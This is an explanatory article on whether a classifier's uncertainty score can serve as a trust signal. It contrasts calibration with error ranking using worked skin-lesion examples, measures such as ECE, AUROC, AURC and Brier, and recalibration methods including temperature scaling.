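# Is a classifier's uncertainty a global trust signal? Calibration, error ranking, and local and monotonic reliability

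## What a classifier's uncertainty is, and three claims made for it

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a photograph of a skin lesion to one of several diagnoses. Its developers train it on many examples with known answers, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers, but it will still make mistakes on new inputs. Many classifiers therefore also output an uncertainty score for each prediction, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The usual advice is to trust predictions more when the score is low.

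In medical imaging, the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends that clinical systems flag uncertain cases for expert review instead of returning a possibly unreliable answer. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a breast-screening routine that Dutch researchers built on this principle. A model reads every mammogram and produces a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. When uncertainty is high, radiologists read the exam twice, as usual. When it is low, the probability alone determines whether the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a newer system from RSNA's conference that indicates how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is.

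In the Dutch routine no radiologist looks at the low-uncertainty exams, so a mistake among them would go undetected. Whether that is acceptable depends on how errors are distributed across the uncertainty scores. The same advice can express three quite different claims about that distribution.

### From an image to a score

An invented clinic uses a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign mole, melanoma and keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). Like most image classifiers, it is a neural network, a layered program whose last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. For one photograph, the logits are 2.0 for mole, 0.75 for melanoma and 0.05 for keratosis. The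 exponentials are 7.39, 2.12 and 1.05, and the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here mole, and that probability, 0.70, is the classifier's confidence.

Because exponentials grow fast, small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Raising the mole's logit from 2.0 to 3.0 lifts the confidence from 0.70 to 0.86. The formula does not guarantee that 70% of the predictions with confidence 0.70 are correct. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and developers have to check it against data.

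The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest probability:

U = 1 − max pₖ

For the photograph above, the score is 0.30. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a good reason to start with this score. If the classifier's probabilities were the true probabilities of each diagnosis given the image, one minus the highest probability would be exactly the chance that the predicted label is wrong. Since the probabilities are estimates, the score is an estimate of that chance.

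Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities and not just the largest:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The three terms for the photograph are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which sum to an entropy of 0.80. Entropy here ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the three classes are equally probable. The Dutch screening routine also uses an entropy, computed from the mean malignancy score of the most suspicious region. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) describes entropy as a standard but incomplete measure, because it does not distinguish a case that is hard in itself from one for which the model had too little training.

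These two scores can disagree about which of two patients is more uncertain. Suppose the classifier gives a second photograph probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. One minus the highest probability is 0.40, above the first photograph's 0.30. But the entropy is 0.72, below the first photograph's 0.80, because the classifier has almost ruled out the last class. The scores can't disagree when there are only two classes, because both then depend only on the highest probability and fall as it rises. With three or more classes, "low uncertainty" means little unless the formula is specified.

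Another family of scores looks at how much several predictions for the same input differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks on the same data, five by default, each from different random starting values, and average their class probabilities. Such a group of networks is an ensemble. A clinic can apply either of the formulas above to the averaged probabilities, or it can measure the disagreement directly by the variance, which Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes in this form for M models:

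variance = (1 / (M − 1)) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Here pₘ can stand for the probability that network m gives to the predicted class, and p̄ for the average over the networks. If five networks all give "mole" a probability of 0.70, the variance is zero. If they give 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45, the average is still 0.70, so the ensemble's highest-probability score is the same as before, but the variance is about 0.05.

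Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it running at prediction time. They pass the same input through the network T times, with different units off on each pass, and take the mean and variance of the T outputs. (Their full formula for the variance adds a constant, which doesn't change the order of the cases.) They were motivated partly by the fact that people often misread a softmax output as the model's confidence, although a model can be uncertain about an input even when that output is high.

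Gal and Ghahramani derived the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages predictions over all settings of a network's weights, counting each setting in proportion to how probable the data make it. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists several challenges to that interpretation, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found it more plausible to regard the passes as an ensemble whose members share their weights. The dispute matters little to a doctor assessing a lesion, who needs the uncertainty score to be high when the classifier is wrong. A sound derivation doesn't guarantee this, and a score without one can still be useful.

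### The risk curve and selective prediction

To say where the errors are takes two definitions. The error indicator E equals 1 if the predicted label differs from the true one, and 0 if they agree. At the moment of use nobody knows E; the doctor sees only U, the uncertainty score. The risk curve connects the two:

r(u) = P(E = 1 | U = u)

r(u) is the share of predictions with score u that are wrong. If the clinic's records hold 300 photographs with a score of 0.30, and biopsies later show that 30 of the labels were wrong, the estimate of r(0.30) is 0.10. The error rate need not equal the score, and if the score is an entropy or a variance, equality would have no particular meaning.

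A risk curve is defined for a particular population of inputs. If the clinic begins to see older patients or buys a new camera, r can change even though the classifier and the formula for U stay the same.

In selective prediction, the clinic picks a threshold t, and the classifier answers when U is at or below t and abstains otherwise. In the running illustration, a dermatologist takes the cases on which the classifier abstains. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office, where a machine reads zip codes and passes the uncertain letters to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) evaluates a selective classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A clinic that lowers t accepts lower coverage in the hope of lower selective risk.

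Selective risk is easy to confuse with the risk curve, but it averages r(u) over all answered cases, so many safe predictions can hide a small group of bad ones at a particular score.

Franc and colleagues compare three ways to formulate the problem of where to set the threshold: assign a penalty to each abstention, cap the selective risk, or require a minimum coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which answers the inputs whose chance of error is below some level and abstains on those above it. The penalty version goes back to C. K. Chow and is the easiest to apply. If a referral is a quarter as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the clinic should refer every case whose chance of error exceeds 0.25. Our first photograph, at 0.30, would go to the dermatologist, provided that 0.30 really is its chance of error. The clinic has only the score as a stand-in for that chance,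 so how well the rule works depends on how closely the score tracks the chance of error.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim concerns averages. Wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than correct ones, taken as two groups:

mean(U | E = 1) > mean(U | E = 0)

This is a simple form of uncertainty–error alignment. Hendrycks and Gimpel base their method for detecting errors on this regularity. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives it as the intuitive requirement for a confidence score.

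A stronger claim, called monotonic reliability, is that the error rate over a stated population never falls as uncertainty rises. For the risk curve r, this means r(u) ≤ r(v) whenever u < v.

The strongest claim removes the restriction to one population. There is a single rising function ρ such that

P(E = 1 | U = u, G = g) = ρ(u)

for every group g and in every setting of use. The groups might be age bands, skin tones or types of lesion, and the settings might be different hospitals or cameras. A score for which this holds is a global trust signal.

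A global trust signal always has monotonic reliability. Any population is a mixture of groups, so its risk curve is a weighted average of theirs:

r(u) = Σ P(G = g | U = u) · ρ(u)

Since the weights add up to one and ρ(u) is the same in every term, r(u) = ρ(u). The pooled curve therefore never falls, however the groups are mixed. This depends on the groups sharing one rising curve. If each group had its own, the weights could shift toward a safer group as u grew, and the pooled curve could fall.

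Monotonic reliability in turn implies that errors are more uncertain on average, unless the curve is flat. Draw two predictions independently at random and call their scores U and V. If the risk curve never falls, the product (U − V)(r(U) − r(V)) is never negative, because the two factors never have opposite signs. If the curve is not flat over the scores that occur, the product is sometimes positive, and then so is its average. That average is twice the covariance of U and r(U), covariance being a measure of whether two quantities rise together. Because r(U) is just the average of E at each score, this is also the covariance of U and E. And since E takes only the values 0 and 1,

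cov(U, E) = q(1 − q) · [mean(U | E = 1) − mean(U | E = 0)]

where q is the overall error rate. A positive covariance therefore means that the errors have the higher average score. If the curve is flat, the covariance is zero and the averages are equal.

Neither implication holds in reverse. The table shows two ways that 72 errors could be distributed across 1,000 invented predictions from the skin clinic.

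| Uncertainty score | Photographs | Errors if the curve rises | Errors if the curve dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 12 (2%) | 30 (5%) |
| 0.30 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 6 (2%) |
| 0.50 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 36 (36%) |

With the rising curve, the average score is 0.35 for wrong predictions and 0.19 for correct ones. With the dipping curve, the averages are 0.32 and 0.19, so wrong predictions are still more uncertain on average. But with that curve, a photograph with a score of 0.10 is more than twice as likely to be misclassified as one with a score of 0.30.

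Suppose the curve still rises, but 100 of the 600 photographs at the lowest score, 0.10, come from a satellite clinic, along with 10 of the 12 errors. The error rate at that score is then 10% in the satellite clinic and 0.4% in the main one. If the satellite clinic also supplied 50 of the photographs at 0.30, with 4 errors, its error rate there is 8%, lower than at 0.10. The pooled figures have not changed, so monotonic reliability still holds for the population as a whole.

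The literature defines an ideal score that is more demanding than monotonic reliability. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if, whenever one input has a lower chance of error than another, it also has a lower score. Geifman and colleagues define an optimal confidence score in nearly the same way. Two inputs with the same score must therefore have the same chance of error. This means that groups share one risk curve if the input alone is enough to tell which group it belongs to, and a shared curve is most of what a global trust signal requires. But both definitions assume a single fixed source of data. A score that is proper at one hospital may not be proper at another where identical-looking images more often turn out to be melanoma.

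How much of this a user needs depends on the job. Monotonic reliability is enough for an administrator who sets one threshold for all patients and cares only about the total number of errors. It ensures that, among rules that use only the score, answering the lowest-scored cases first gives the fewest errors at any given coverage. The doctor in the satellite clinic has one patient, with a score of 0.10. At that score, the chance of a wrong label is one in fifty on the pooled curve but one in ten for this doctor's patients. The doctor can read the score correctly without considering where the patient comes from only if the score is a global trust signal.

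## Calibration and error ranking are different properties

A classifier can be calibrated without ranking its errors well, and vice versa. If it is calibrated, a doctor can read an uncertainty score of 0.30 as a probability, meaning that three in ten predictions with that score are wrong. The doctor can also use the scores to rank photographs, treating one at 0.30 as more doubtful than one at 0.10 and less doubtful than one at 0.50. This ranking requires only that wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones.

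### Confidence that matches accuracy

Write C for the classifier's confidence. The top prediction is calibrated if, for every value c that occurs,

P(E = 0 | C = c) = c

For the score U = 1 − C, this fixes the whole risk curve: r(u) = u.

A stricter definition covers the full list of probabilities. For every list p that the classifier outputs, and every class k,

P(Y = k | output is p) = pₖ

where Y is the true class. Take all the photographs to which the skin classifier gives 0.70 for mole, 0.20 for melanoma and 0.10 for keratosis. Suppose 70% of them are moles, 28% melanomas and 2% keratoses. The confidence is then exactly right, but the melanoma probability is eight points too low. Calibration of the whole list implies calibration of the top prediction, because the top probability is one of the entries. The example shows that the reverse fails. When the question is whether to trust the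 label, researchers usually check only the top prediction, and "calibration" without further comment means that here.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = E[ |P(E = 0 | C) − C| ]

Nobody can observe P(E = 0 | C) directly, so evaluators sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute

ECE ≈ Σ (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

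where bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, acc_b is the share of them that are correct and conf_b is their average confidence. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, describe ten bins of equal width as standard practice. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, use fifteen, which they give as the most common choice.

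### Errors at the back of the queue

Error-detection AUROC measures the ranking. Draw one wrong prediction and one correct prediction at random, with scores U₁ and U₀. Then

AUROC = P(U₁ > U₀) + ½ P(U₁ = U₀)

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of errors a threshold catches against the share of correct predictions it flags by mistake. An AUROC of 1 means that every error has a higher uncertainty score than every correct prediction, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how scores compare with each other, so squaring a set of positive scores, or dividing them all by a thousand, leaves it unchanged. A doctor therefore can't use AUROC to find the chance of error at a particular score.

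The risk–coverage curve shows the same ordering in the terms of selective prediction. Arrange the n predictions from least to most uncertain. Let the classifier answer only the first k, and write Rₖ for its selective risk. The curve plots Rₖ against the coverage k/n, and its area is roughly the average height:

AURC = (1/n) Σ Rₖ

A lower AURC is better. An error in place i adds 1/k to Rₖ for every k from i onward, so the most confident errors raise AURC the most. Among 100 predictions, an error in first place adds 0.052 to AURC, while an error in last place adds 0.0001. AUROC instead falls by the same amount each time an error moves above a correct prediction, wherever in the ranking that happens.

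Even a perfect ordering has some area under its curve, because at full coverage the classifier has to answer everything, including the inputs it gets wrong. For many predictions with an overall error rate of q, this area is close to q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Geifman and colleagues subtract it from AURC and judge the ordering by the remainder, the excess AURC.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

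Two hypothetical classifiers each label 100 photographs and get 80 right. Classifier A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80. Classifier B gives a confidence of 0.99 to each of its 80 correct predictions and 0.98 to each of its 20 wrong ones.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.988 |
| ECE with one bin | 0 | 0.188 |
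| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Excess AURC | 0.178 | 0 |

Every comparison between one of A's wrong predictions and one of its correct ones is a tie, and ties count half, which gives 0.5. A's AURC is for a clinic that breaks these ties at random. B's average confidence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.988, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.188.

A clinic using classifier A knows that one label in five is wrong but cannot tell which. Classifier B's labels with a score of 0.98 are always wrong, so a doctor who took that score at face value would be misled. A clinic using B could avoid every error by accepting only labels that score above a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99, but someone would first have to compare the scores with biopsies to find that threshold.

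Singh and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with less extreme hypothetical plots: an ECE of 0.06 with an AUROC of 77.4%, and an ECE of 0.18 with an AUROC of 99.46%. They nevertheless argue that the two measures are linearly related. With one bin and an overconfident classifier, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. For the accuracy they then substitute

π(1 − π)(2 · AUROC − 1) + ½

where π is the share of correct predictions. If that were right, a better ranking would automatically mean a lower ECE. But the expression gives 0.50 for A and 0.66 for B, when both have an accuracy of 0.80. It is the average accuracy of a rule that sorts predictions into "correct" and "wrong" at many different thresholds, which is not the accuracy of the classifier's labels. Handing B's confidences to different photographs shows that the link fails. Give 0.99 to all 20 wrong predictions and to 60 of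 the correct ones, and 0.98 to the other 20 correct ones. The one-bin ECE is still 0.188, but AUROC has dropped from 1 to 0.375.

### The Brier score contains both

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is an average squared error. Its general form covers all the class probabilities. Applied to the top prediction alone, it is the average of (C − A)², where C is the confidence in that prediction and A is 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

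Let a(c) be the accuracy among predictions with confidence c, and ā the overall accuracy. Within the group at confidence c, the average squared error is (c − a(c))² + a(c)(1 − a(c)): the squared gap, plus the variance of an outcome that occurs with probability a(c). The total variance ā(1 − ā) equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of a(C) between groups. Substituting one into the other gives a split that goes back to Allan Murphy in 1973:

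Brier = E[(C − a(C))²] − E[(a(C) − ā)²] + ā(1 − ā)

The first term is miscalibration. The middle term, discrimination, is subtracted because it is good for accuracy to differ between confidence levels. The last term is base uncertainty, which depends only on how often the classifier is right.

For A the terms are 0, 0 and 0.16, for a Brier score of 0.16. For B they are 0.192, 0.16 and 0.16, for a score of 0.192. A has the better (lower) score, although only B can separate errors from correct predictions. B's fault is also easier to fix. If the clinic replaces 0.99 with 1 and 0.98 with 0, B's score falls to zero, but no new value for A's single confidence level can bring its score below 0.16.

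Discrimination is not quite the same as error ranking, because the term is a square and doesn't depend on whether correct or wrong predictions get the higher confidence. If B gave 0.99 to its wrong predictions and 0.98 to its correct ones, its discrimination would still be 0.16, but its AUROC would be 0.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the total as a measure of calibration. Ding and colleagues reject it because it rewards better predictions as well as better calibration. But a simulation study by Dieye and colleagues found the Brier score and log loss to be better guides to calibration than binned ECE. Reporting the three terms separately would avoid the dispute, but the first two require an estimate of a(c), which is also the difficulty with ECE.

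### ECE is hard to estimate

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Ding and colleagues trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed ECE with ten bins. In the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, confidence and accuracy differed by only 2.15 percentage points. But only half of the predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were correct, and accuracy between 0.90 and 0.96 was below 73%. The gap for the whole bin was small because most of its predictions had confidence above 0.98, where confidence and accuracy matched well.

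Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 50 predictions with confidence 0.72, of which 41 are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.78, of which 34 are correct. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though its more confident predictions are less accurate.

Very narrow bins have the opposite problem and overstate miscalibration. If A's confidences differed very slightly from one photograph to the next and each photograph had its own bin, the accuracy in every bin would be 1 or 0. The gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.2 for 80 photographs and about 0.8 for 20, giving an ECE of 0.32 even though A's confidence is almost exactly right on average. Ding and colleagues propose bins that adapt to where the predictions lie. This helps with the crowding in the top bin, but the ECE still depends on a binning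 rule.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) examines what a finite dataset can guarantee about the true calibration error of a two-class classifier. This error is the average of |s − η(s)|, where s is the predicted probability of the positive class and η(s) is the actual share of positives at that score. Nobody can estimate it without some assumption about η. Assuming continuity isn't enough, because however much data an estimator uses, it is wrong by at least a fixed amount for some continuous η.

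Ciosek and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to assume a limit on how much η moves up and down in total. If η never falls, that total is at most 1, and they think this reasonable for a trained classifier. But no finite sample can confirm the assumption, and it is closely related to monotonic reliability, so a bound that relies on it is poor evidence that the error rate rises with uncertainty. The second solution is to add a little random noise to each score before using it, which smooths η enough to limit its slope, whatever its original shape. In tests on film reviews, spam and images, noise with a width of about 0.016 barely reduced classification performance.

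Ordinary binned ECE estimated the calibration error very well on three of four synthetic problems with known answers. On the fourth, its error stayed large and did not shrink as the data grew. The guaranteed bounds did tighten with more data, but slowly. In theory, halving the gap between the bound and the truth takes about eight times the data with the noise method. Certifying the calibration error to within 0.01 or 0.02 took about ten million examples. Small studies can still be useful, because a guarantee that covers every possible case takes more data than a reasonable estimate in a typical one. But a hospital with a few hundred biopsies can't conclude much from the difference between an ECE of 0.02 and one of 0.03, especially if the two were computed with different bins.

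### What AURC mixes in and what it leaves out

AUROC needs no bins, but it can mislead anyone comparing classifiers that make different numbers of errors. Ding and colleagues showed this by changing their CIFAR-10 network's 300 least confident correct predictions to wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 95.30% to 92.30%, and the altered version did not do better at any threshold. Yet AUROC rose from 93.71% to 98.08%, because the new errors all had low confidence and were therefore easy to detect. AURC, where lower is better, correctly worsened from 0.438% to 0.605%.

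Excess AURC would have improved slightly despite the damage, falling from 0.33% to 0.30%. It subtracts the area for a perfect ordering, which the formula puts at about 0.11% for the original network and 0.30% for the damaged one. The conflict largely disappears when accuracy is fixed. Ding and colleagues prove that, in this case, one classifier has the better risk–coverage curve at every point if and only if it has the better ROC curve at every point.

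AURC is sensitive to accuracy, which makes it useful to someone buying a system but a poor measure of the uncertainty score. A classifier with a 2% error rate and random uncertainty scores has an AURC of 0.020. That is better than classifier B's 0.022, even though B assigns every error a higher uncertainty than every correct prediction. Without the accuracy, a reader can't tell from the AURC whether a system is good at the task or at detecting its own mistakes.

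AURC also gives every error the same weight. Two skin classifiers would have identical risk-coverage curves if their 20 errors fell at the same places in the uncertainty ranking, even if one mistook moles for keratoses and the other mistook melanomas for moles.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include the severity of each error in the curve. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions for language models. Half are answerable, and half should be refused, for example because information is missing. A correct answer or a proper refusal scores 1. A wrong answer to question i subtracts Lᵢ, and refusing an answerable question subtracts a fixed C_R, set at 2. To obtain the Lᵢ, they had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where failure would do the most and the least harm. On 1,500 questions, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from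 25 human annotators. For each evaluated system, Lei and colleagues then keep the k most confident responses, replace the others with abstentions, and average the utility over all values of k. UtilityAUC is this average, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The costs change the rule for when to answer. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, answering an answerable question earns p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing earns −C_R, so the system should answer when

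p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

With C_R = 2, the threshold is 0.40 for a question with L = 4 and 0.85 for one with L = 19, so a 70% chance of being right is enough for the first question but not the second. The single cutoff in Chow's rule is best only if every wrong answer is equally harmful, which is rarely true in a skin clinic.

Lei and colleagues also prove that two systems can have equal accuracy and different UtilityAUC. Their results for 20 language models fit this, but two features of the main comparison weaken the evidence. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUC values were 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. Gemini also refused 90% of the questions that called for refusal, against 82% for MiMo, so the penalties for wrong answers explain only part of the difference. The comparison also used only whether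 each model answered or refused, not a graded confidence. In a separate test on 3,000 questions, asking five models to state their confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.065 in every comparison. Their stated confidence evidently contained information about which answers to keep that the choice to answer or refuse did not.

### Correlation is a poor substitute for ranking

Some researchers report the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error. It is the covariance of U and E divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it is positive whenever wrong predictions have a higher average uncertainty score than correct ones. A few extreme scores can be enough to raise that average. Suppose three wrong predictions score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and every correct one scores 0.2. The wrong predictions average 0.37, so the correlation is positive, but two of the three rank below every correct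 prediction and AUROC is only 0.33.

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, found disagreements of this sort in real classifiers. They work with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples held out from training to judge how plausible each class is for a new input. In their main version, the plausibility of a class with probability t is roughly the share of held-out examples whose true class received a probability of t or less. One of their scores, U₁, leaves out the leading class and adds up the plausibilities αⱼ of the others, ranked from second to last among K classes:

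U₁ = (1 / log₂ K) Σ αⱼ log₂(j / (j − 1))

The logarithms are weights that decrease with rank: 1 for the second-ranked class, 0.58 for the third and 0.42 for the fourth. The comparison of U₁ with simpler scores used Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and a network that labels 88.4% of the photographs correctly.

| Score | Error-detection AUROC | Correlation with error | Correlation with log loss |
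|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 73.0% | 0.236 | 0.677 |
| One minus highest probability | 82.4% | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| Second-highest probability | 88.8% | 0.490 | 0.469 |
| U₁ | 89.5% | 0.492 | 0.495 |

Replacing entropy with U₁ raised AUROC by more than 16 points but lowered the correlation with log loss from 0.677 to 0.495. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so a correct prediction can have a higher log loss than a wrong one. For example, a correct label with a probability of 0.30 has a log loss of 1.20, while a wrong label has a log loss of 0.80 if the true class came second at 0.45. An uncertainty score can therefore follow log loss well and still rank low-probability correct predictions above errors.

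The table supports conformal scores less strongly than its first and last rows suggest. The second-highest probability gives nearly the whole gain and requires no held-out data. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, entropy and U₁ both reach 83.3%. When Chau and colleagues calculated plausibility in three other ways, one minus the highest probability detected errors better than U₁ in all seven of their tests.

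On Caltech-101, the correlation with error itself rose along with AUROC, so the conflict there is between two targets, error and log loss. In other results from the same work, a higher correlation with error came without a higher AUROC. On CIFAR-100, converting the second-highest probability into a plausibility raised its correlation with error from 0.428 to 0.490. The conversion can't reverse the order of any two predictions, and AUROC stayed at 80.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a score based on the range of possible entropies correlated much more strongly with error than one minus the highest probability did (0.497 against 0.353), but its AUROC was slightly lower (89.3% against 90.8%).

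A correlation between uncertainty and error is easier to interpret for a clinic alongside the share of errors found among the most uncertain cases. Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) report both figures in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*. Their model forecasts whether a patient will be cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented at the next visit, and their uncertainty score is the standard deviation across an ensemble of five models. They developed it on one group of patients and tested it, without retraining, on 300 patients from a different study. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.341, and the most uncertain 30% or so of the records contained about 61% of the misclassified cases.

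The error rate was thus about twice the average among those records and a little over half the average among the others. The model's balanced accuracy on the 300 patients, the average of its accuracy for each of the three diagnoses, was 0.749. If about a quarter of all its forecasts were wrong, then roughly half of the uncertain ones were wrong, as were about one in seven of the others. A clinic that sent the uncertain 30% to a specialist would catch most of the errors but still rely on many wrong forecasts for the other patients.

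## Why better calibration can leave error ranking unchanged or worse

A developer who finds that a classifier is overconfident usually recalibrates it rather than retraining it, because recalibration takes less work. The developer uses labelled examples held out from training to learn a function that turns each confidence into a more accurate probability, then applies that function to every later prediction. The ranking of the predictions may stay the same, improve or get worse, depending on the function.

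### Stretching, pooling and binning

Suppose first that the recalibration function is strictly increasing, so it keeps predictions in the same order of confidence. AUROC and the risk–coverage curve then can't change, while ECE can fall almost to zero. The user gains a confidence score that works in rules based on probabilities, such as Chow's rule for referrals.

Two older methods keep the order less strictly, and both create ties. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the observed outcomes. Where accuracy drops as confidence rises, it pools the neighbouring confidences and replaces each with their joint accuracy. Histogram binning divides the confidence range into bins and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin.

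The 1,000 invented photographs from the skin clinic illustrate the effect of ties. If confidence is one minus the score, the ECE is 0.128 for both the risk curve that rises (2%, 10% and 30% errors) and the one that dips (5%, 2% and 36%). The table shows the results of recalibrating the scores in four ways, measured on the same photographs.

| Recalibration | ECE | AUROC if the curve rises | AUROC if the curve dips |
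|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.778 | 0.675 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.778 | 0.716 |
| Binning that merges scores 0.10 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.671 | 0.716 |
| One bin for everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each score gets its own error rate | 0 | 0.778 | 0.756 |

All four are perfectly calibrated on these data, yet AUROC runs from 0.5 to 0.778. When the curve rises, isotonic regression pools nothing and leaves the ranking unchanged, while merging the two lowest scores discards a real difference between a 2% and a 10% error rate. When the curve dips, the same merger helps because it replaces a wrong order with a tie. Giving each score its own error rate helps more because it moves the photographs at 0.30 ahead of those at 0.10, which no order-preserving function can do. In a small sample, though, a dip may be due to chance, and isotonic regression keeps a clinic from treating it as real.

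Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same confidence, which destroys the order within the bin and makes the choice among tied cases effectively random. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against binning for this reason, although it earlier lists binning, incorrectly, among the methods that preserve the order. Much of the ranking can be lost because many networks assign most cases a confidence just below 1, so a single bin may hold most of the data. A clinic can avoid this by using the original score to order the cases and the binned value to tell the doctor how often such cases go wrong.

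A recalibration method that can reorder predictions does not necessarily rank them better. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling learn a separate adjustment for each class, so they can change the order of predictions. Rabanser recommended both in his August 2025 thesis to improve ranking. Two months later, he and Papernot warned against them, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which these methods and histogram binning consistently lowered AUROC.

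### Temperature scaling

The most widely used method of recalibration is temperature scaling, which comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them less equal. At T = 2, the confidence for the clinic's first photograph, with logits of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, falls from 0.70 to 0.52. Dividing every logit by T leaves the largest one largest, so the predicted label never changes.

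In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, temperature scaling reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any of 15 bins from 35.5% to 4.7% for one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Histogram binning reduced it to 7.0% and isotonic regression to 10.4%. On Reuters, a text dataset, temperature scaling increased the largest gap from 14.0% to 25.5%, though this measure can depend on a bin with very few predictions.

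With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference d between the two logits:

C = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When a classifier chooses only between "malignant" and "benign", its score rises with d, the difference between the two logits, at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore can't change the order of two predictions, and AUROC stays exactly the same. The scores do change, so a clinic that keeps its old referral threshold may refer a different number of patients.

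With more classes, the confidence is

C = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ / T))

where dⱼ is how far the logit of class j lies below the top one, and the sum covers all the other classes. Two predictions can now change places. Take two inputs to a classifier with 11 classes. Input A has one close rival to the leading class and nine hopeless ones, with logits of 10, 9 and nine times −20. Input B has no close rival but ten moderate ones, with logits of 10 and ten times 6.

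| Temperature | Confidence for A | Confidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

At T = 1, B's ten rival classes each get little probability, and together they get less than A's single close rival. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes with logits far below the top one, which lowers B's confidence more than A's. The two confidences are equal at T ≈ 1.30, and A's is higher at every temperature above that. As T approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the gap between the top logit and the next highest. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. The choice of T therefore affects how much the lower-scoring classes count in the ranking, although the developer chooses T to fit the probabilities, not the ranking.

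Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example of such a swap but argue that swaps are rare, because two given inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a pair is swapped if its confidences cross anywhere between temperature 1 and the fitted temperature, even if the fitted temperature is not the crossing point. The number of pairs that cross depends on the network and the number of classes, so it has to be measured experimentally.

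### The part of the gap that recalibration cannot reach

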